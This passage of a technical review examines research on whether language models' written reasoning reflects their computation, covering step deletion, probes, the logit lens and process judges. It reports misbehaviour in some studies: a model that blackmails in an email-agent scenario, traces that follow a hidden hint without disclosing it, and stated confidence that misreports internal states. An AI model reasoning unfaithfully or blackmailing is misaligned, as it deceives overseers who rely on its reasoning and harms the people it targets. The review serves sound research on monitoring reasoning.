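Here that gives 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5. The more dependably a model checks its work, the lower the advantage of those checks. They similarly note that when a model always solves a logic problem, a step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero. They don't consider this a flaw, because advantage is meant to show where the outcome was decided. But it means readers can't tell from a low figure whether a check was useless or the model was always going to make it.

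The same point affects another of the paper's findings. The share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces that were more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onward, without ever dropping below that level, was 24 percent with reasoning off and 61 percent with reasoning on. The paper concludes that reasoning mostly helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each rollout includes all the reasoning the model writes after that step, so a high probability at the first step shows only that the model will probably reach the correct answer, perhaps with the help of checks it hasn't written yet.

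### Picking out the important steps by reading

Advantage measures each step's importance, so Du and colleagues could test whether a reader of the trace can tell which steps mattered. This is the most direct test so far of whether traces reveal useful checking, although it covers every kind of step, not only checking, and the readers were language models. Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each received the problem, the correct answer, the complete response and one step, and estimated how much the step changed the probability of the final answer. The researchers also trained the same four models on examples with measured advantage to produce "critics".

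They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the proportion of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random ranking scores about 0.02 because only about 2 percent of steps are consequential. A perfect reader would score about 0.6 rather than 1 because the measured labels contain noise.

The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, which is better than chance but only about a ninth of the highest possible score. The trained critics did much better on responses with wrong final answers than on those with correct ones.

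| Final answer | Chance | Trained critics | Ceiling | Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.02–0.03 | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | about 0.02 | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

When a critic chose its highest-confidence steps in correct solutions, at least five out of six were not consequential. Its success on wrong answers is also less impressive than it looks, because the consequential step in those responses was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

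These results come from traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with reasoning off, and the results for Qwen3-8B were similar. With reasoning on, the critics scored 0.037 to 0.066, against a ceiling of about 0.3 and a chance level of 0.005. The judges improved with size, but nobody has run the test with judges as strong as today's best models, or with human readers. The critics hardly improved with size, which suggests that the text contains only part of the information. The advantage of a check depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which a single trace doesn't record.

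Readers apparently can't tell which check in a correct solution kept the answer from being wrong, though they can still follow a check and judge whether it is mathematically sound.

### Removing sentences from frontier models' answers

The True-Thinking Score and advantage are hard to apply to closed models, because developers rarely let outsiders see a model's probabilities or restart it partway through its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, use a cruder method that works on almost any model. They ask for a step-by-step solution, delete one sentence, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and check whether its answer changes. They measure necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer. To test sufficiency, they show the model the question with only one sentence and check whether it gives its original answer.

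Here are some of the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Answer changed when a sentence was removed | Answer recovered from one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. Reasoning is "genuine" if writing steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if writing steps helps but no single step matters much, and "decorative" if neither is true. They attribute the high necessity of individual steps in o4-mini and R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

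The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. The researchers also tested it on film reviews, which it had to label "positive" or "negative". Removing a sentence of its reasoning changed its answer 88.3 percent of the time, and it recovered its answer from the review and a single sentence of reasoning only 1.6 percent of the time. Random guessing would have recovered it about half the time. The most likely explanation is that most of these tests returned no readable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The same problem could affect other reasoning models in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had high necessity when sorting news stories into four topics, but it sorted only 36 percent of them correctly.

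The researchers found one such problem themselves. A bug in the program that read the answers had put Claude Opus's necessity on the news stories at 73 percent. After they fixed it, the figure was 3.5 percent.

The low figures are more believable but have a fairly innocent explanation. The model can still see the question, which is enough for any of these models to solve a grade-school problem. Solutions also repeat intermediate results. If one sentence works out that 16 × 9 = 144 and the next begins with 144 × 25, deleting the first loses nothing. Kimi-K2.5 got 2 percent of the GSM8K problems right when it had to answer directly and 96 percent when it wrote out its steps. The steps clearly mattered as a group, yet removing any one of them almost never changed the answer.

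Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this kind of redundancy. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing a sentence can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can't be higher than 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1 percent on the film reviews, and they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum, so the model could have only two. If either route is enough, damaging one of them never changes the answer, and one route can be to read the question again.

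### Training on right answers alone

A fairer test of reinforcement learning's effect is to measure the same model before and after training. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* with small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it on 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection, which includes mathematics, logic puzzles and operations on grids of numbers, and rewarded it based only on its final answers.

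They used two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is high if the model settles on its answer only towards the end of the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token, force an answer, and compare the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the whole trace:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens, pₖ is the probability after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could use the trace. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if both attempts give the same answer. A trace can pass with steps missing, so a high SR doesn't prove that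 every step is there to check, but a very low SR means the trace gives an outside reader little useful information.

Training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On geometry problems, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes and intersections and then used them. On a task of rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

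The researchers also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended up low, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the measures detect something real, because the traces that seemed not to matter were mostly on tasks where reasoning wasn't needed.

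To raise low scores on eight tasks, the researchers first trained the model to imitate just 64 worked explanations by o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. Rewarding CIR or SR directly also raised both, without lowering accuracy.

Rewarding CIR might discourage models from checking their work, though. Once a model has settled on an answer, each further token confirming it adds almost nothing to the sum but still counts towards T. A model that solves a problem and then carefully checks its answer will therefore have a lower CIR than one that solves the problem the same way and stops.

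These models were small, and many of the tasks weren't mathematical, but the results are still evidence against the idea that rewarding right answers is enough to make a model rely on its written reasoning.

### Edited traces are unnatural inputs

A model may ignore an altered sentence simply because it was altered. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in scenarios where a model running a company's email can blackmail or expose someone. They inserted sentences into its reasoning that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or came from other traces. To get the others, the researchers resampled the model from the insertion point and kept its own continuations that had the intended meaning.

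The handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. This is partly because the handwritten and borrowed sentences were more likely to have no effect on the neighbouring text. In the blackmail scenario, this happened with 24.5 percent of handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4 percent of resampled ones.

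The main results are about decisions rather than mathematics, so the effect may differ in size for mathematics, but it probably goes in the same direction. Changing a number in the middle of a derivation makes that line contradict the lines around it, which is at least as conspicuous as an out-of-place sentence. Scores based on such edits therefore probably understate how much models use their steps.

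The model may also write a deleted step again. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the content of a sentence stopped reappearing, and found that statements of a plan were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone. Similarly, when Long and colleagues blocked rechecks, the models sometimes rechecked anyway. A single deletion would make such a check look unimportant when the model had only postponed it.

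### Redundant steps and unfaithful ones

A step that makes no difference to the answer isn't necessarily misleading. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total really did the second addition. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, offer a way to distinguish redundancy from unfaithfulness. They map which earlier steps each step logically needs, then estimate how strongly the model's prediction of each step depends on the text before it. Reasoning is inefficient to the extent that this dependence goes into steps that don't lead to the answer, and unfaithful to the extent that it goes beyond the steps that are logically needed.

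The True-Thinking Score measures only how much a step affects the answer, so it can't distinguish inefficient reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a model finds 45 divisors with the formula and then lists them all to check. If each line of the list follows from the lines it needs, the recount is inefficient but faithful. Suppose instead that the model guesses 45 in its first line and then writes a derivation that never mentions the guess. If the guess strongly influences what the model writes in the derivation, the reasoning is unfaithful, even if it is short and every step leads to the answer.

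Across mathematical and other multi-step problems, both properties were weakly or inconsistently related to whether an answer was correct. Models did tend to be less certain when their answers depended on steps beyond the logically necessary ones.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) audits step removal and similar measures on FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark whose annotations mark which traces are unfaithful. The best predictor of these annotations was whether the answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.696. Most of the traces marked unfaithful had wrong answers, so a measure can appear to detect unfaithfulness by detecting errors. Such a measure gives little help with a trace that looks sound and ends in the right answer.

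Step-by-step scores can also miss unfaithful reasoning when the steps do affect the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginnings of these traces into prompts without the hint. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, so the written reasoning carried the hint's influence. Usually no single sentence was responsible. The model also stopped to reconsider less often when a hint was present, with the word "Wait" appearing 30 percent less often.

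## Reading the answer from a model's internal state before it is written

Altering or resampling a step shows how much the answer depends on it, but not when the model arrived at the answer. In the earlier trace that went from 35 divisors to 45, the recount may have produced the answer or only confirmed one the model already had. Researchers have several ways to look for an answer before it appears in the text. They tend to find it early for easy questions and much later for questions that take several steps.

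### Three ways to find an answer early

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The final layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token, but activations can also hold information the model uses later, such as an intermediate result.

In the simplest method, the forced answer, researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer at once. Zhao's and Yu's teams also used it. A forced answer doesn't show that the model had already settled on that answer, since the model has to give one either way.

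A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something, such as which option the model will choose. Probes can detect information that the model never uses, and they can miss information that is encoded in a form they aren't built to detect.

The logit lens needs no training. It feeds activations from an intermediate layer directly into the model's last stage, which turns them into word probabilities. Because these probabilities are for the next word, the lens might show almost no sign of an answer that the model has worked out but is not about to write. Just after "3,600 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5², so", for example, the next word is likely to be something like "the", even if the model has already worked out that 3,600 has 45 divisors.

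### Easy recall and hard science

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, neither of them a mathematics test. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At each step, the researchers compared the probe's prediction and the forced answer with the model's final choice. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and name the option the text was heading towards, or answer "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

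On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved at similar rates.

The researchers measured this gap as 0.417 for R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Each figure is the difference between the slopes of Gemini's accuracy and the probe's accuracy over the trace, so it doesn't measure how much earlier the answer was readable. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, a probe that stays at 90 percent while Gemini climbs from 50 to 90 percent would give a figure of about 0.4. A figure near zero means only that the two rise at about the same rate, and the probe could still be more accurate throughout. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which had gaps of 0.435 on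 MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Boppana and colleagues use the term "performative reasoning" for a model's continued deliberation in text after its answer can be read from its internal state. In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the phrase "New World Order". The probe had over 90 percent confidence in the final answer before the model had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

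The evidence is about timing, although the word "performative" suggests pretence. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the other options before committing. Gemini's instructions probably widened the gap too, because they were to prefer "N/A" to an early guess and to treat a discussion of the options as neutral.

It is also unclear whether the probe only reads the answer from the model's internal state or works out part of it itself. A simple linear probe, which looks at one token at a time, predicted R1's choice on MMLU-Redux only 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. The probe that reached 88 percent combines information from all the tokens so far, so it might be doing some of the work. The researchers tried to rule this out by training the same kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to about chance. But a probe trained on random labels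 would fail to predict the answer however much work it could do. The forced answers are better support because they show the same pattern without a trained probe.

### Whether reversals mark real uncertainty

Gemini also marked the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. In traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout, 2.0 percent of R1's steps on MMLU-Redux were marked this way, compared with 4.5 percent in the other traces.

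The difference is real but weaker than the paper's abstract claims, which is that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. The published rates imply that about 15 percent of R1's reversals came from traces in which the probe's confidence stayed very high throughout, and that those traces contained about 28 percent of all steps. The remaining traces didn't all contain large shifts either, since they would include a trace in which confidence held steady at 85 percent.

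If reversals reflected changes in the model's internal state, we might expect the probe to shift at about the same time. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe as elsewhere, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps and the size of shift the researchers chose. A "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but poor evidence that its internal state changed at that moment.

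Individual traces can be clearer. In one, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer had reached 90 percent by the time the model wrote about the difference between the two versions. The text and the probe's prediction then both switched to another answer, as we would expect if the check was working.

### Steps that come after the answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that labelled R1's sentences) reports a much more general mismatch. The researchers applied the logit lens to nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including MATH-500. At the end of each step, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the right answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two matched at 61.9 percent of steps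 on average, and at about the same rate on MATH-500 alone.

It is hard to say how bad 61.9 percent agreement is, because both measures are yes-or-no and would often match by chance. If the lens detected the answer at 40 percent of steps and the text had given it at 40 percent, with no connection between the two, they would still match 52 percent of the time. Both measures also track only the right answer. If a model confidently works toward a wrong answer and the right one never comes up, both measures are "no" at every step and so agree perfectly.

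The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. They call the largest, at 58 percent, "confabulated steps", and describe them as text that the model writes after its answer has settled. But in practice they counted any step where the lens and the text differed on whether the answer had arrived and the probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.02.

Nothing in this definition requires the probability to be high. A step would qualify if the text had already given the answer and the lens stayed near zero because the next word was going to be something else. Several of the paper's own results suggest that this is a serious problem:

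- Gemma 3 27B compresses its output probabilities, which keeps the signal flat. All 5,880 of its mismatches came out as confabulated. Li and colleagues treat this as an artefact of that model, and without it the overall share is 56.5 percent.
- About 85 percent of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens had not detected the answer at least two steps before the text gave it.
- On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, the text tended to give the answer before the lens detected it.

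The lens can miss an answer, as it did in one MATH-500 solution. Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16, the correct answer, but the lens gave that answer a probability of 0. The probability rose to 1 at the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The researchers acknowledge that in such derivations the lens may detect the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

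The lens may also detect an answer too early. On ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, the models were nearly always wrong when they had to answer directly and over 94 percent right when they could reason first. Yet the lens often detected the right answer well before the text gave it, in one case by the first step. If the answer had settled that early, it is odd that the models did so badly without reasoning. The paper also finds that written reasoning helps most where the timing agrees least, but this result depends on ProsQA. The correlation is −0.42 with ProsQA and 0.09 without it.

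To test whether the signal affects the output, the researchers removed the component of the activations that corresponds to the answer token. At most, this changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 puzzles. But they report the intervention strength that had the largest effect, and some of the resulting text turned into repeated fragments of a word. Such damage could change an answer for reasons unrelated to when the model settled on it.

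### Why a flat signal doesn't show that a check was empty

Li and colleagues argue that even if the lens works and the probability of the right answer is high, the confabulated steps aren't genuine checks, because the answer never changed during any of the 1,704 such steps they examined. They reason that if the model were verifying its work, it should have revised its answer at least occasionally.

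But they selected these steps because the signal barely moved. A check that exposed an error would have moved the signal and so been excluded. A sound check of a right answer should also change the signal very little, so the lens can't be used to distinguish such a check from empty repetition.

A separate test provides better evidence. In 1,733 traces, the researchers swapped a confabulated step for text of the same length from another trace, left the rest in place, and had the model give a short final answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It fell by 2.0 points when they replaced a nearby step instead, and by 2.1 when they replaced a random step.

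The models therefore seem to have relied less on the confabulated steps than on others, but the difference is under two points, and no single step mattered much on average. The researchers also chose the confabulated step at which the right answer was most probable, where a check had the least room to help. Results also varied by task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing the step lowered the score by 8.8 points.

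In another test, the researchers cut each trace at a confabulated step or at a neighbouring one and made the model answer. Across all the benchmarks, accuracy was 2.8 points higher when they cut at the confabulated step, which suggests that the model did not need what came next. On MATH-500 it was only 0.3 points lower, which gives no reason to think that the confabulated steps in mathematics contributed less to the answer than the steps around them.

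Neither test introduced an error for a check to catch, as the True-Thinking Score does by altering the earlier steps.

Li and colleagues also tried prompting for more checking by adding "Wait, let me verify each step" after the first solution. This raised the average accuracy of each of the four models they tested by 0.7 to 20 points. Some of the largest gains are suspicious, however. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0 to 40 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so its first answers may have been unreadable. On PrOntoQA, the same prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 87.5 to 65 percent.

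### Arithmetic that the model works out as it writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using much simpler problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to copy each equation, substitute known values and solve, so that "B = 5" appears before "A = 6" in the solution. Nine models solved these problems with nearly perfect accuracy.

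The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every variable at every token position and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its solution, the best probe recovered A in only 18 percent of cases and B in 51 percent. Once the model was writing, probes recovered each value almost perfectly, usually a few tokens before it appeared in the text. When a problem included an equation that the answer didn't need, no probe reliably recovered the value from that equation at any point, so the models may never have calculated it.

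Linear probes can miss information, as Boppana's comparison of probes shows, so the low figures before the solution are not conclusive. The team therefore also used activation patching. They ran the model on a second problem with a different answer, saved its activations, and copied some of them into the run on the original problem. If the model then gives the second problem's answer, the copied activations must have carried the information that determined it. Activations from the written solution could switch the answer in this way, but those from the problem statement had little effect. Each result depended mainly on the most recent line that gave a value it needed.

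Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the model's computation. That seems right for these problems, but the worked examples determined when each value would appear, and the solutions contained no checks. The study is therefore good evidence about steps that calculate something for the first time, but it didn't test whether recalculating the same sum would have any effect.

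### How difficulty reconciles the results

These findings are compatible if the timing depends on how much work a question requires from a particular model. A model can often recall a fact while it processes the question, so the answer is readable before the trace begins. When a question requires a long chain of calculations, the model has to write intermediate results, and the answer becomes readable only as it writes them.

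Boppana's results for smaller models support this. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, a probe could read the full R1's answer almost immediately. For a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The small model may have to work out answers that the large one can simply recall.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison across tasks in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They forced an answer before the first sentence of a trace and again after every sentence. In the abstract, they emphasise that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, but that average includes tasks in which the model only had to choose a software tool or write a search query. The table separates the results by task. The ranges cover five models, one of them at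 two levels of reasoning effort, and the last column is for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Questions on which the forced answer changed at least once | Accuracy lost by answering with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1–13% | not reported |
| Writing a search query | 12–47% | not reported |
| Multiple-choice questions | 32–50% | 15 points |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 69–92% | 60 points |

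The title therefore describes what happens in mathematics poorly. The models usually didn't have their final answer at the start, and Qwen3-4B lost most of its accuracy when it had to answer straight away.

Many of the changes lasted only a few sentences. Without these, Qwen3-4B changed its answer 1.6 times per mathematics problem instead of 7.2, and it wrote about half of its reasoning tokens after the last remaining change.

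Datta and colleagues then trained a probe to stop the model when its current answer was likely to be final. On the mathematics problems, stopping early enough to cut 41 percent of the tokens lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while cutting 58 percent lowered it by 20.5 points. The test set was small, so these figures are rough. Some of the later text clearly still helped the model reach correct answers, and the probe sometimes stopped the model too early.

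On harder problems the answer settles later, but the model usually keeps writing after that. On problems from AIME 2026, about a third of the tokens came after the last lasting change to the answer. Models tend to verify more towards the end of a trace, so many of their checks probably come after the answer has settled. This fits Kang's finding that most checks confirm the existing answer. On a hard problem, a check earlier in the trace has a better chance of changing the result.

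### Whether the internal state shows that an answer is right

All of these methods try to detect which answer a model will give, or when. For self-checking, it would be more useful to know whether the model's internal state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, using five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They divided traces into sections at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each section. They then trained a probe to predict from the activations at the end of each section whether its answer was right.

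The probes did fairly well in mathematics. For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on MATH separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84. Its calibration error was 0.03, meaning its predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of right answers by about 3 percentage points on average. When the researchers used the same probe on AIME problems, the AUROC fell to 0.76 and the calibration error rose to 0.28. The probe could still rank answers moderately well, but its probabilities were no longer trustworthy.

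A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, so training on long reasoning traces may strengthen this signal. The signal also appeared before the model had written the answer. About a tenth of the way through a section, the probe predicted whether the coming answer would be right with roughly 65 percent accuracy, rising to 79 percent at the end. But about 77 percent of the answers were right, so a rule that called every answer right would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

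A good AUROC doesn't show what the probe detects. As in ThinkARM's regression, the answers come from many problems, so the probe may only be detecting which problems are easy. It might also be detecting hedging in the text. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would at least remove the effect of difficulty.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for factual questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, 0.07 to 0.24 lower than its overall AUROC, depending on the dataset. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking the most common answer. The probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer, and was much weaker at identifying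 which of the model's answers were right.

This affects how to read Zhang's conclusion that reasoning models hold information about correctness but fail to use it. The evidence is that stopping the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an answer saved 24 percent of the tokens on MATH, with almost the same accuracy (88.2 percent instead of 88.6). But a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy could produce a similar saving by stopping early only on those problems. Stopping early also didn't raise accuracy, so the result shows that the model generated unnecessary tokens but doesn't show that it could have used the information to fix its mistakes.

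Models may hold correct information that they don't use. When Llama3.2-3B got one of Kudo's arithmetic problems wrong, the probe had often found the right value earlier in the solution. The researchers don't know why the model then wrote a different value.

There is stronger evidence that models fail to report information contained in their internal states. Theron found that stated confidence barely changed at a model's first wrong step. Xi and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence had 5 to 38 times the calibration error of a probe on the same models. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence was off by an average of 53 percentage points, while the probe was off by 1.4.

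They then trained the model to state the probe's scores itself, by replacing the confidence figures in Qwen3-14B's own traces with those scores and training the base version of the model on the edited traces. On types of question outside the training data, the average calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The finished model no longer needed a probe.

These results are for factual questions. On MATH-500, the same kind of probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Since the signal mostly concerns the question rather than the particular answer, a model trained this way might warn a user that a problem is probably too hard for it without being much better at choosing between two candidate answers, such as 35 and 45.

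## Finding errors and omissions in the written reasoning

Most users don't have the access needed to probe a model's internal state, so they can only read its written reasoning or have another model read it. This works fairly well for finding wrong steps, although even good judges miss many of them in difficult proofs. It works less well for finding omissions, because the written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer and still read as a complete argument.

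### How a process judge works

A process judge looks for the first wrong step in a written solution. Many judges are general language models prompted to check the steps in order. Others are process reward models, which developers train to score each step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and passes the solution if no step scores that low.

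The standard test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. One problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model's solution correctly subtracts 360 to get cos 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two have opposite signs. A model checking this solution should name that step as the error. The next step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°.

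Unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications count as errors too. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if fewer than three of five experts agreed. This removed about 30 percent of the solutions, so the rest are probably easier to judge than average.

The experts marked only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a model calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the next steps may follow correctly from the wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logic and science, asks only for the first error for the same reason.

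The score, called F1, combines two figures:

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a, the share of flawed solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the first wrong step, and b, the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 0. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90.5 percent of sound solutions but found the first error in only 28.2 percent of flawed ones. Its F1 was 43.0, while a simple average would have been 59.

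### How well judges do

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and o1-mini scored 87.9. Small specialised judges have improved since then, but *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a judge with 14 billion parameters, still well below o1-mini. Theron's judge, Claude Opus 5.5, would have scored about 91 on its own test set, though it could compare each attempt with a correct solution.

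The ProcessBench solutions come from 2024 models, and weaker models' mistakes tend to be easier to catch. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent olympiads and similar competitions, and most were open-ended. Experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake. The table shows how some of the judges did on three tasks, using the same kind of score.

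| Judge | Is the whole solution right? | Is each step right? | Which step is the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The best judges could usually tell whether a solution contained an error but were much worse at identifying the first error. The prompt accounts for part of the difference. When the judges marked every step and the researchers took the first step marked wrong, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini's to 62.8, though several weaker judges did worse.

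Weak judges mostly fail by approving nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. More reasoning helps. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its step score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

The three models that wrote the solutions also judged their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 missed the most in Gemini's solutions as well, so Gemini's errors may simply be harder to find.

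Pandit and colleagues also found that the share of their own steps that the models judged correctly was larger than the share they had got right, and suggest that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison sets a low bar, because a judge that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, and so would match the second share without catching any errors.

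Later models still miss many defects. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports step-level scores of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on about 200 records. When Opus 4.6 reported a defect, it was right 82 percent of the time, but it missed more than a third of the defects.

Awarding partial credit is also difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as two experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same grade on 58 percent of the solutions and were within a point of each other on 85 percent.

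### Where an error shows and where it began

A judge can notice that something is wrong and still blame the wrong step. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's ages add up to 25, that Ann will be twice as old as Ben in four years, and that a model has to find Ben's age. It writes:

1. Let A and B be their ages now, so A + B = 25.
2. In four years Ann will be twice as old as Ben, so A + 4 = 2B.
3. Then A = 2B − 4, so 3B − 4 = 25.
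4. So B = 29/3, or 9⅔.

The second step is wrong because Ben also gets four years older. It should be A + 4 = 2(B + 4), which makes Ben 7. But a quick reader could easily accept that step and only become suspicious at the fourth, which gives a fractional age even though its algebra is correct.

In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a judge to trace such errors back to their source. An ordinary step-by-step judge checks whether each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Theirs also checks whether the step provides a valid basis for the next one. If the two results conflict, it breaks the steps into smaller ones and checks again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each in turn, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

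On 400 solutions to grade-school math problems from ProcessBench, this helped only slightly. It found 0 to 6 percentage points more of the first errors than a judge that only works forwards, depending on the underlying model. The model with the largest gain also accepted fewer of the sound solutions, 91 percent instead of 97 percent.

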